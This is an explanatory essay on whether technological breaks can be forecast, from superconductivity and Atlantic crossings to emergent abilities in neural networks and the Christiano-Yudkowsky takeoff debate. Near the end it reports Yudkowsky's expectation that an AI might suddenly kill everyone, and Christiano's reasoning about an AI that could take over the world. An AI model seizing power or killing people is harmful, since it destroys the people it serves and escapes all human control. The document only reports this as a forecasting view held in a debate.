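Before 1986, physicists had a good theory of superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, and it made the coming break harder to foresee. The BCS theory of 1957, named after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, explains that vibrations in a crystal can bind electrons into pairs, which move without resistance. Heat breaks the pairs up. In the theory's simplest form, a material superconducts below a temperature of about

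*T* = 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ)

where Θ describes how fast the atoms vibrate, expressed as a temperature, and λ measures how strongly the vibrations bind the electrons. With Θ at 300 kelvin, *T* is 12 kelvin if λ is 0.3, 28 if it is 0.4 and 46 if it is 0.5. So the formula itself sets no limit at 30 kelvin. A limit follows only if the binding cannot get much stronger, and physicists had reasons to think this, since strong binding tends to make a crystal unstable.

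AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that theory apparently put the upper limit for superconductivity at around 30 kelvin. Past data seemed consistent with that limit, since the record temperature had risen slowly from about 4 kelvin in 1911 and was still below 30. A forecaster who trusted the theory would have given a jump to 90 kelvin a lower probability than someone who knew only how often jumps happen in technology.

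In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found signs of superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Most physicists were searching for superconductors among metals and alloys, but Bednorz and Müller chose oxides because they suspected that electrons and vibrations might interact unusually strongly there. They therefore had a reason to expect something that others did not. The material was a greater surprise than the temperature, which was only 26 years ahead of the trend.

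The larger jump came in 1987, when YBa₂Cu₃O₇ reached 93 kelvin. The extra 58 kelvin took one year, compared with about 141 years at the old rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. This jump was easier to foresee. A group led by Paul Chu had found that the first ceramic superconducted at higher temperatures under pressure, eventually above 50 kelvin. This suggested that smaller atoms might have a similar effect by pulling the crystal together, and yttrium atoms are smaller than the lanthanum atoms they replaced. Someone who knew about these experiments could have expected, months ahead at most, that a related material would superconduct at a higher temperature, although hardly at 93 kelvin.

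Physicists understood why superconductivity happened much better than they understood its maximum temperature. The old limit failed even for the materials that BCS theory describes. In 2001 researchers found that magnesium diboride, a conventional superconductor, works up to 39 kelvin. According to Centro de Física de Materiales' *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?* (2025), researchers are still trying to establish how high that temperature can go at ordinary pressure.

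### Progress waiting behind a threshold

When Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, they took about 16 hours and averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liners. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend in ships. But the first flights covered only hundreds of feet, and a crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years before one flew that far, so the first crossing added all those gains in speed to the Atlantic record at once.

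People could have foreseen this jump by tracking how far aeroplanes could fly instead of tracking the record. In 1909 Louis Blériot flew about 22 miles across the English Channel, and in 1913 Roland Garros flew about 480 miles across the Mediterranean. The longest flight over water had therefore doubled a little more than once a year, and at that rate it would reach 1,600 miles in 1915. Two flights are weak evidence for a forecast, but people were already planning for an Atlantic crossing. The *Daily Mail* offered a prize for one in 1913, and an American team was preparing to attempt one in August 1914, with a stop in the Azores, when war broke out. The size of the jump was easy to predict because people knew roughly how fast aeroplanes flew.

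The width of the Atlantic determined how large a jump in crossing speed the intercontinental missile would produce. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must gain enough speed early on to coast the rest of the way. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, an object launched at 45 degrees travels a distance of *v*² ÷ *g*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is gravitational acceleration. To cover 2,850 kilometres, about the shortest Atlantic crossing, it must launch at 5.3 kilometres per second, which gives a crossing speed of a little over 7,000 knots. Grace gives about the same figure. Aeroplanes were crossing at a few hundred knots, so the first missile to cross was bound to produce an enormous jump. According to Grace, someone who saw that rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could plausibly have forecast the jump.

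The German engineers who built the Paris Gun could predict from their own calculations how high its shells would rise, but that information was secret. They built the gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles, compared with a previous known record of around one mile. When the first shells landed in March 1918, many Parisians assumed that an aeroplane too high to see was dropping bombs. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time, and that nobody had thought it worth building.

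The table sorts the main cases by what a well-informed person could have predicted at the time.

| Forecast | Whether | When | How large | What |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb, in 1934 | As a possibility | No | Roughly | The principle, but not the material |
| Nuclear bomb, in early 1939 | As a possibility | No | Roughly | Uranium, but not a working design |
| Chicago reactor, in November 1942 | Yes | Within days | Yes | Yes |
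| Superconducting ceramics, before 1986 | Hardly anyone | No | No | Only as a hunch |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, at the end of 1986 | Some further rise | Roughly | No | A related ceramic |
| Atlantic flight, in 1913 | Yes | Within a few years | Yes | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, in the early 1950s | Probably | Roughly | Yes | Yes |

The best forecasts of timing came from people who could measure how far they were from a threshold and how fast they were approaching it. People without those measurements had little idea of the date, even when they were right about the outcome. Sometimes the date depended largely on one person. Eight years passed between the two Atlantic telegraph cables, mostly for lack of support. Grace thinks the businessman Cyrus Field's persistence may have brought the second forward by years.

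### Forecasting a break without a date

A forecaster who knows only the hazard rate of a break can still work out the chance of one within a given period. At 2% a year, the chance of ten years without a break is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one break is about 18%.

Suppose a metric will be at 100 in ten years if the trend continues, and a break before then would add 500. The median forecast, which the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, stays at 100 as long as the chance of a break is below 50%. If that chance is 18.3%, the mean forecast is 100 + 0.183 × 500, or about 191.

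| Chance of a break per year | Chance within ten years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 105 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 148 |
| 2% | 18% | 100 | 191 |
| 7% | 52% | 600 | 358 |

If the chance of a break is 2% a year, the outcome will be either 100 or 600, with an expected value of 191. Someone who wants the best chance of being exactly right should predict 100. An insurer who has promised to pay £1 for every unit should set aside £191 per contract, because about one contract in five or six will cost £600. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of a break and still publish very different numbers, and readers can't tell from a forecast of 100 whether the forecaster considered a break at all.

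One metric is too few to check a 2% annual hazard rate, because a decade with a break and a decade without one are both quite possible. Among 100 unrelated metrics, about 18 should have a break within ten years, and a count below 11 or above 26 would be a reason to doubt the rate.

The first two rows of the table use Sempere's rates, which are 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random and 1% a year for one that will have a break at some time. For AI, he guesses a 30% chance that there will be a large, clear discontinuity and, if so, a 2% chance each year that it happens. Over ten years, that gives 30% of 18%, or about 5.5%. This is close to Shah's starting point, although they were estimating different things.

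### Extrapolating from one break to the next

Past breaks might themselves form a trend. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) used this idea to forecast a sharp rise in the world economy's growth rate. He fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. In his fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years during hunting, every 909 years during farming and every 6.3 years during industry, although the economy has not fully reached this last rate. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and each new growth rate was over a hundred times the one before. If this happened again, output would double in days or weeks. Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within the next century.

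If the forecast is right, the next break will have followed from a trend in earlier breaks rather than a trend in industrial growth. But three periods contain only two changes of pace, by factors of 246 and 144. If the next factor comes from the same bell-shaped distribution, on a logarithmic scale, as these two, the standard formula gives a 95% range for the new doubling time of about 49 minutes to 12 years. Growth at the upper end would be slower than industry's, so two cases cannot establish that the next change will speed growth up.

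A third factor of 150, from an earlier period, would narrow the range considerably, to between 3 and 58 days. That precision would depend on the earlier period being comparable. Before humans there was no economic output to measure, so a forecaster would have to use something like the size of animal brains.

Hanson's predictions of when growth would speed up changed between 1998 and 2000. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he used a model of investment to predict a switch to much faster growth in roughly 150 years. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he argued from past growth periods that a change might come within about 50 years, with a new doubling time of between a month and four years. By 2000 he put the change within a century and the doubling time in days. These essays use different methods and data, so they do not contradict each other outright,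 but a well-established trend would produce more consistent predictions.

The data are also poor. Hanson relied mainly on a series by the economist Brad De Long, and Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* raises the question of how anyone knows what the world produced in 5000 BC. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who has modelled such figures himself, points out that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits if nobody specifies how far the data may stray from it. He doubts that sophisticated mathematics adds much to verbal argument here. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* notes that the record could instead reflect one continuous acceleration, in which case there were no earlier breaks to extrapolate from.

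A weaker claim survives these objections. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective", on which we may distrust every detailed model of growth and still give some probability to another acceleration, because growth has sped up greatly before. That probability depends on how we measure the time between changes. Two changes in two million years would suggest a chance of about 0.01% per century, and two in the last 10,000 years about 2%. But if each period ends after output has doubled eight times, or grown 256-fold, an economy that doubles every 15 years gets there in 120 years. The chance of a change within a century might then be better than even. A forecaster can't tell from the two past changes alone whether to count in years or in doublings, because she would also need to know what caused them.

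## Can jumps in AI ability be forecast from smaller models or earlier training?

Neural networks are one of the best places to test whether people can predict discontinuities. Researchers can train the same small network hundreds of times, watch when its abilities appear, and look inside it for the cause. This kind of repeated experiment is impossible for historical events such as the industrial revolution, so it is harder to find out what made growth speed up then.

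A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Its average error, called the loss, usually falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. Scores on particular tasks rise less smoothly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) traces the debate about this to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who pointed to tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then suddenly improve. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent and held that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

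This makes unpredictability part of the definition, but only for a forecaster who knows nothing except smaller models' scores on the same task. Most later research has looked for something other than those scores to measure.

### How much depends on the scoring

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

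| Accuracy on each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A model that gets 60% of the steps right will more likely than not score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, so a researcher who counts only completed tasks sees no progress until accuracy on each step is already high. Scoring the individual steps shows steady progress and makes it possible to calculate the rest of the second row in advance.

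The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. Snell and colleagues make this point about policy, where the result people care about may be all or nothing. But the jump in the example is no longer surprising because, as with Captain Cook's arrival, a trend in another quantity predicts it.

The calculation works only if the mistakes are independent and the steps are similar. If nine steps are easy and one is hard, the success rate equals the accuracy on the hard step, and a jump there would need its own explanation. Some jumps also remain under a smoother score. Snell and colleagues looked at MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. They measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers, and still found a sudden improvement on both. The choice of score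 explains some jumps, but a forecaster can't assume that it explains all of them.

### Extrapolating a curve that bends

The simplest scaling law is a power law:

*y* = *a* + *b* · *x*^(−*c*)

Here *y* is the error, *x* is whatever the developer increases, such as the number of training examples, and *a* is the error that remains however large *x* gets. If *a* is 0 and *c* is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the error. When *a* is 0 and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line, so it has no breaks.

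Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins several such lines with bends. With one bend, it is

*y* = *a* + *b* · *x*^(−*c*₀) · (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*)

The bend is at *x* = *d*. When *x* is far below *d*, *x*/*d* is tiny, so the last bracket is almost 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with slope −*c*₀. When *x* is far above *d*, the bracket behaves like (*x*/*d*)^(−*c*₁), so the slope becomes −(*c*₀ + *c*₁). A smaller *f* makes the bend sharper.

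The table shows two curves that both bend at 400 examples. They start at 100% error and end up falling at the same rate (*a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c*₀ = 0, *c*₁ = 2), and only *f* differs.

| Training examples | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with a gradual bend (*f* = 0.5) | 94% | 80% | 64% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Error with a sharp bend (*f* = 0.05) | 100% | 100% | 99.97% | 93% | 25% | 6% |

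With the gradual bend, the error has fallen by a fifth after 200 examples, which gives a forecaster a trend to extrapolate. With the sharp bend, it has fallen by only about one part in ten million, which no experiment could measure. A forecaster at that point couldn't distinguish the curve from one that bends at 500 examples or never bends.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. Averaging over more than a thousand training runs at each dataset size, they found a sharp bend at about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the rest of the curve accurately only if their data included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the bend. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many runs, they still needed data from at least 415 examples, almost exactly where the bend was. Unlike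 the neutron count in Fermi's reactor, the plotted error shows almost no sign of a sharp bend beforehand.

The formula does well on curves whose bends are already partly visible. On a standard collection of results, it extrapolated more accurately than four other formulas on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks. Caballero and colleagues tested it on data they had held back, which matters because a formula with enough bends can fit any smooth curve. But they say there is currently no way to extrapolate past a further sharp bend that lies well beyond the data.

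A forecast with margins of error can still miss a jump. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a network on artificial scaling curves to predict a range of outcomes instead of a single line. They note that when a curve is flat, the model may have learned all it can or may be about to improve sharply. They nevertheless decided not to train their network to expect new breaks in a falling error curve, because such breaks are "inherently too difficult to predict" and allowing for them would make every forecast extremely vague. The resulting margins therefore assume that no new break is coming.

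Lee and colleagues trained their forecasting model to expect one kind of break. In a pattern called double descent, a model's error falls, rises for a while, and then falls again. They had seen enough rising curves turn downwards to treat a rise as a sign that a fall would follow. This prediction depends on other curves, because the rising part of a single curve doesn't show that a fall is coming.

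*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several quantities that change at once, such as the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the length of training. The position of a bend in one quantity can then depend on the others. Suppose a bend occurs wherever parameters × examples = 1,000,000. A network with 1,000 parameters would reach it at 1,000 examples, and one with 4,000 parameters at 250. A researcher with only 300 examples could therefore see the bend by using the larger network, and then estimate where it lies for the smaller one.

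The paper tests the formula on a task known for showing no visible progress during the first few hundred training steps. The network sees 40 binary digits and must say whether the number of ones among four particular digits is odd or even, without being told which four. The formula extrapolated the network's performance accurately, but a simulation showed that, even without noise, it can't predict a bend in the curve unless the data used to fit it comes close enough to that bend.

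### Bringing the jump within reach

Imagine a cook whose stove can't heat water above 95°C. At sea level, the water never boils. But it boils at about 86.5°C at 4,000 metres, 90°C at 3,000 metres and 93°C at 2,000 metres. The cook could extrapolate from these that water boils at close to 100°C at sea level, without ever seeing it boil there.

Snell and colleagues use a similar method to predict when language models will become able to do a task. A model that is too weak only guesses when it is given a question and a handful of worked examples in its prompt. Finetuning, which means training a model further on many examples of the task, can let weaker models do better than chance. The more examples they use, the weaker the model can be. They measure how strong a model must be to beat chance after finetuning on various numbers of examples, then extrapolate down to the handful in an ordinary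 prompt.

They measure a model's strength by its loss on the original training text, which gets lower as models improve. For each amount of finetuning, they describe the score as

score = *B* + *A* · max(*E* − loss, 0)

The score stays at *B*, roughly the result of guessing, until the loss drops below *E*, and then climbs in a straight line. *E* is the kink they want to predict. They found that it moves with the number of finetuning examples, *D*, approximately as

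*E* = *C* + *k* · (log *D*)^*α*

Suppose *C* is 1.75, *k* is 0.05 and *α* is 1. The table gives the loss at which the ability would appear.

| Finetuning examples | 8,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at which improvement starts | 2.20 | 2.10 | 1.99 | 1.83 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could measure the first three values and predict the fourth. The developer would then expect the ability to appear without finetuning once a future model reached a loss of 1.83.

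Snell and colleagues tested the method on models whose later progress they already knew. They used partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, which did little or no better than guessing, to predict when the ability would appear in models with 7 and 13 billion. They did this for MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CoLA, a test of whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the correct loss. The researchers then removed the strongest models from their data to see how early they could have made a successful prediction.

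| Task | Computing power needed for the ability, compared with the strongest model used to predict it |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

How much warning this gives depends on how fast developers scale up. If a company used four times as much computing power every year, a factor of 4.3 would give it slightly more than a year of warning, and a factor of 1.9 would give it less than six months. The lead is also not always reliable. For GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed even though another, made with weaker models, succeeded.

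Forecasters get much longer leads than these once an ability has started to improve. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI, which used models trained with a thousandth of the computing power to forecast how well a larger model would do at a task that smaller models could already partly do.

They also made one real forecast, about APPS, a set of hard programming problems that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear in a LLaMA 2 model with about 325 billion parameters, probably between 250 and 500 billion. The largest model they could test had 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast.

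Another limitation is that finetuning can help predict when an ability will appear only if researchers have already thought of that ability and have examples of it to train on. Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Finetuning may speed up a change that further training would have caused anyway, or bring out something the model could already do. They warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

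### Train the same model again

A forecaster can also mistake luck for a threshold. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they don't see how different it would have been with another seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds. In one task, the networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks did well, others failed, and few fell in between. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

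As a simplified example, suppose every failed network scores 5, every successful one scores 95, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Size of network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Most common score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Average score | 14 | 23 | 41 | 59 | 77 | 86 |

The score that networks get most often jumps between sizes 3 and 4, although the chance of success changes no more there than in the step before or after. Someone who trains one network of each size has about a 50% chance of seeing a single clean jump, but only a 19% chance of seeing it between sizes 3 and 4. In other cases the jump comes earlier or later, or the scores go up and down.

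A forecaster should try to predict the probability that the next model will have an ability, such as 60%, rather than simply whether it will. With a few hundred training runs of each size, she can measure a success rate of 2% or 5% while nearly every network still fails, and then extrapolate that rate. One run of each size would show only failures, with no trend to extrapolate.

Zhao and colleagues think their results count against both sides of the dispute about emergent abilities. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring alone did not cause the jumps. But the size at which a particular series of models jumps depends partly on chance, and it can be much larger than the smallest size at which some network succeeds.

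A threshold remained at that smallest size. Networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. At three layers, a group of very successful networks appeared abruptly. Even a forecaster with unlimited runs of smaller networks would have seen no successes to extrapolate from before this point, though she would have had a warning before most networks succeeded.

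Testing this on large models would be extremely expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models again on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the smaller models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. All the larger models scored around 25% or better.

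This shows the same pattern in real language models, though for a modest ability. The two groups of models differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Since most of each network was the same in every run, the experiment can't show how much a large model would vary if researchers retrained all of it.

Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined language models of five sizes from the Pythia series, with ten seeds for each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all twenty models of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times, so an individual model can be far from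 the average trend.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words affect its next prediction. When a model suddenly learned a task, several heads had just settled into a useful pattern. The researchers copied these patterns from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it, and the earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. This is good evidence about the cause, but the method can't forecast a jump because it requires the later version to know which patterns to copy. To forecast a jump, the researchers would need to find some part of the mechanism that forms before it.

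### A precursor inside the network

Researchers have traced one ability of language models to one part, an attention head known as an induction head. If a text mentions "Dr Okonkwo" and "Dr" appears again later, this head lets the model predict that "Okonkwo" will follow, even if the name was not in its training data.

The mechanism needs two stages. First, a previous-token head in an early layer attaches to each token (a word or part of a word) some information about the token just before it, so "Okonkwo" carries a record of having followed "Dr". When "Dr" appears again, the induction head finds the earlier token with a matching record and copies it as the prediction. The induction head has nothing to match without the previous-token head, so the previous-token head has to form first. It is a precursor in the strict sense because it comes before the ability and is part of its cause.

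Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested how well the precursor predicts when the ability appears. He trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seeds on an artificial language with many repetitions. The ability to copy appeared suddenly, between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. An existing formula uses the training settings to predict when induction heads will form, but all 30 networks had the same settings, so it gives the same prediction for each.

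Howe recorded when the previous-token head in each of the 30 networks passed a fixed strength. The networks passed it in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The median lead time between this precursor and copying was 975 steps, about 15% of the time until the ability appeared.

The loss ranked the networks equally well (rank correlation 0.977), but its median lead time was only 50 steps because it started to drop sharply only when the ability was already forming. A signal with a very high rank correlation can therefore still be almost useless as a warning.

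Howe predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the precursor, and he fixed this rule before running two blind tests on new networks. The forecast was right for all 10 networks in the first test, which used wider networks and a language with fewer repetitions, and for 9 of 10 in the second, which used a different artificial language. If the ability were equally likely to appear at any point in the original 1,750-step range, always guessing the same 300-step interval would be right only about 17% of the time. Because he tested only 20 networks, the rule's true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

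The lead time turned out to vary with the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, the gap between the precursor and the ability became 2.27 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the precursor typically appeared 84% of the way through the training needed for the ability. He therefore proposed a proportional rule, in which multiplying the precursor's training step by 1.11 to 1.36 gives the range of steps where the ability should appear.

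This rule was right for all five networks in another blind test, but it is much less precise. If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the rule predicts that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800, an interval of 1,250 steps instead of 300. The ratios in the five networks ranged only from 1.16 to 1.23, so a narrower rule might also work. Howe does not know why the ratio is so stable.

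### When the precursor gives a false alarm

A good precursor should also be absent when no break is coming. Howe tested this by training networks that could not learn to copy, either because their language had no repetitions or because they had only one layer. In the simple languages, the precursor never gave a false alarm. Climate scientists can't make this comparison for the Atlantic, because they have no version of it that cannot collapse.

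In these languages, a previous-token head was useful only for copying. Howe therefore designed a harder language in which the previous word also helped predict the next one directly. The head now formed for a different reason, and the precursor gave a false alarm in all 10 networks that could not learn to copy.

So a precursor tied to the cause can still be misleading if the same component has another use. Similarly, a delivery of bricks may come before a new house, but it is much weaker evidence of one in a town where people also use bricks for garden walls.

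Howe found a better rule for the harder language. He gave a warning only if the precursor was present and the network had begun to copy slightly better at the same time. Neither sign was reliable alone, but together they gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked networks. They also put the 10 networks that did learn to copy in exactly the right order, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. With only 10 blocked networks, though, a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 25% would still give no false alarms about 6% of the time.

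Howe's paper is a single-author preprint about one ability in small models. He recorded his predictions before running the tests, but in his own public repository rather than with an independent body. He also reports several predictions that failed, which makes the successful ones more credible.

Larger models trained by other organisations provide some support. In three families of public language models, Howe found that the previous-token head formed before the ability to copy. One OLMo-2 model had the head after training on 1 billion tokens but could not yet copy. It could copy by the next version he tested, at 21 billion tokens. Howe could confirm the order of events in these models but not the precise timing, because developers save only occasional versions and usually release only one training run for each set of settings.

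Most abilities that worry people have no known precursor. To find one, researchers would first have to work out what the ability consists of and which parts a network learns first. A large developer would also need many comparable runs to measure the precursor's lead time, and some runs in which the ability could not appear to measure false alarms. Howe accepts that frontier developers currently have neither set of runs. His results show that people can forecast a jump in an individual training run when they understand the jump's mechanism, which is more than Wei's definition allowed for, but they don't provide a general method for forecasting jumps whose mechanism is unknown.

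### Grokking and the moment of escape

In some training runs, a network seems to have finished learning and then suddenly improves, which researchers call grokking. For example, a network learning addition on a clock with 97 hours, where 90 + 10 makes 3, might be trained on only some of the possible sums. It soon memorises these and answers them perfectly, but does badly on all the others. Many thousands of steps later, it suddenly starts to get the others right too. During the wait, a forecaster who watches only the network's scores can't tell whether it is about to generalise or never will.

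Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, suggest that the network is stuck in a stable state. A barrier separates it from a better state, because every small change to the parameters at first makes the network worse. The network crosses the barrier only by chance. Each training step uses a small random sample of the examples, so the adjustments are noisy, and eventually a run of them carries the network across. A random shock can tip a lake or climate into another state in a similar way.

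Physicists have a formula for the average time such an escape takes:

average time = *τ*₀ · e^(Δ*E*/*T*)

Δ*E* is the effective height of the barrier, *T* is the strength of the noise, and *τ*₀ sets the timescale. In a neural network, *T* is proportional to the learning rate divided by the number of examples in each sample. The average escape time grows exponentially with Δ*E*/*T*. If Δ*E*/*T* is 5, the average escape takes about 148 times *τ*₀. Halving the noise raises Δ*E*/*T* to 10 and the average escape time to about 22,000 times *τ*₀.

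To test this, Ersoy and Wiesner put small networks into the worse state. A network that started from random values reached the better state after about 10 passes through the training data, while one put in the worse state stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then improved abruptly. When they varied the learning rate, the time networks took to leave the worse state closely followed the formula (*R*² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit).

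If this is how grokking works, it may be possible to predict the rate at which networks escape but not when a particular network will. Ersoy and Wiesner do not draw this conclusion, but it would follow if each pass through the data gave the network the same small chance of escaping. Suppose the average wait is 5,500 passes. The chance of escaping would then be about 0.018% per pass, and half of all networks would escape within about 3,800 passes. But 5% would escape within about 280, and another 5% would take more than about 16,500. A network that hadn't escaped after 5,000 passes would have the same expected wait as one that had just started, so watching it for longer wouldn't improve the forecast.

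The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from networks that had only 170 parameters and could represent only linear relationships. The researchers had trapped most of these networks on purpose. Ersoy and Wiesner present the mechanism as a candidate explanation, and they think the word "grokking" may cover several different processes.

Other experiments suggest that at least some grokking is preceded by a measurable warning sign. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updated two copies of a network on the same two samples of training data, in opposite orders. The more the copies differed afterwards, the more the order of learning mattered. This difference rose sharply before grokking in all 15 runs on a task with nested brackets, and in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on SCAN, a task in which networks turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions.

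Xu also changed the training to test whether the signal was connected with the cause of grokking. Strengthening the effect the signal measures made grokking come about 32% sooner on SCAN and about 50% sooner on the bracket task. Suppressing a related part of the training process delayed or prevented grokking. These results are hard to explain if grokking depends only on a lucky sequence of adjustments, unless the signal shows that the barrier is getting lower.

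A forecaster would still have trouble using the signal to name a date. In the slowest runs it appeared after only 3% to 10% of the time until grokking, so a signal at step 5,000 could mean grokking at step 50,000 or at step 167,000. Xu fitted a formula to the lead times on SCAN:

lead time = 0.149 × (step at which grokking occurs)^1.18

It fits most of the runs well but can't hold for very slow ones. For a network that groks at step 115,000, it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, so the warning would have to come before training began. These runs also provide little evidence about false alarms, since 27 of the 29 grokked.

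Howe's own experiments on grokking show that a warning system can stop working when the training method changes. Using 466 earlier training runs, he built a system that combined several measurements and gave few false alarms. On new runs of the same kind, its median lead time was 10,400 steps, or 60% of the wait. When he changed the training method so that the overall size of the parameters no longer showed how close a network was to generalising, the median lead time dropped to zero. The new method had made the measurements that prevented false alarms misleading. A simpler signal, based on what the network had learned, still gave thousands of steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms when networks only seemed to be making progress.

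## What divides those who trust AI trends from those who expect a break?

AI as a whole develops only once, so forecasters have to decide how far to trust its trends without the repeated experiments that are possible with small networks. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, debated this at length in 2021 without reaching agreement.

Their first long exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), starts with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being one technology among many to transforming the world. Christiano predicts that world output will double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so people would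 see several years of astonishing growth before anything more extreme. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

Christiano expects a smooth takeoff, but it need not be slow. He imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would total only twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on). He also isn't certain that takeoff will be smooth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

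### Why a worse version usually comes first

Christiano argues that anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier. If it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that could transform it. Whoever trained the weaker one would make enormous profits for those six months. He therefore expects the most powerful system to arrive in a world that slightly weaker systems have already changed.

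Christiano also thinks that heavy investment smooths progress. In a second conversation, in November 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed two claims behind this view. The first is that giant leaps are surprising when many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress. The second is that many people usually work on a problem when solving it is worth a lot of money. Christiano claims only that both typically hold.

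A simple calculation shows why the first claim is plausible. Suppose a team looking for an improvement that would double a program's performance has a 10% chance of finding it each year. If only one team is looking, the improvement may well lie unused for a decade, along with several others, until a newcomer finds them all at once. If fifty teams are looking independently, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one finds it within a year, so improvements enter use one by one, soon after they become possible.

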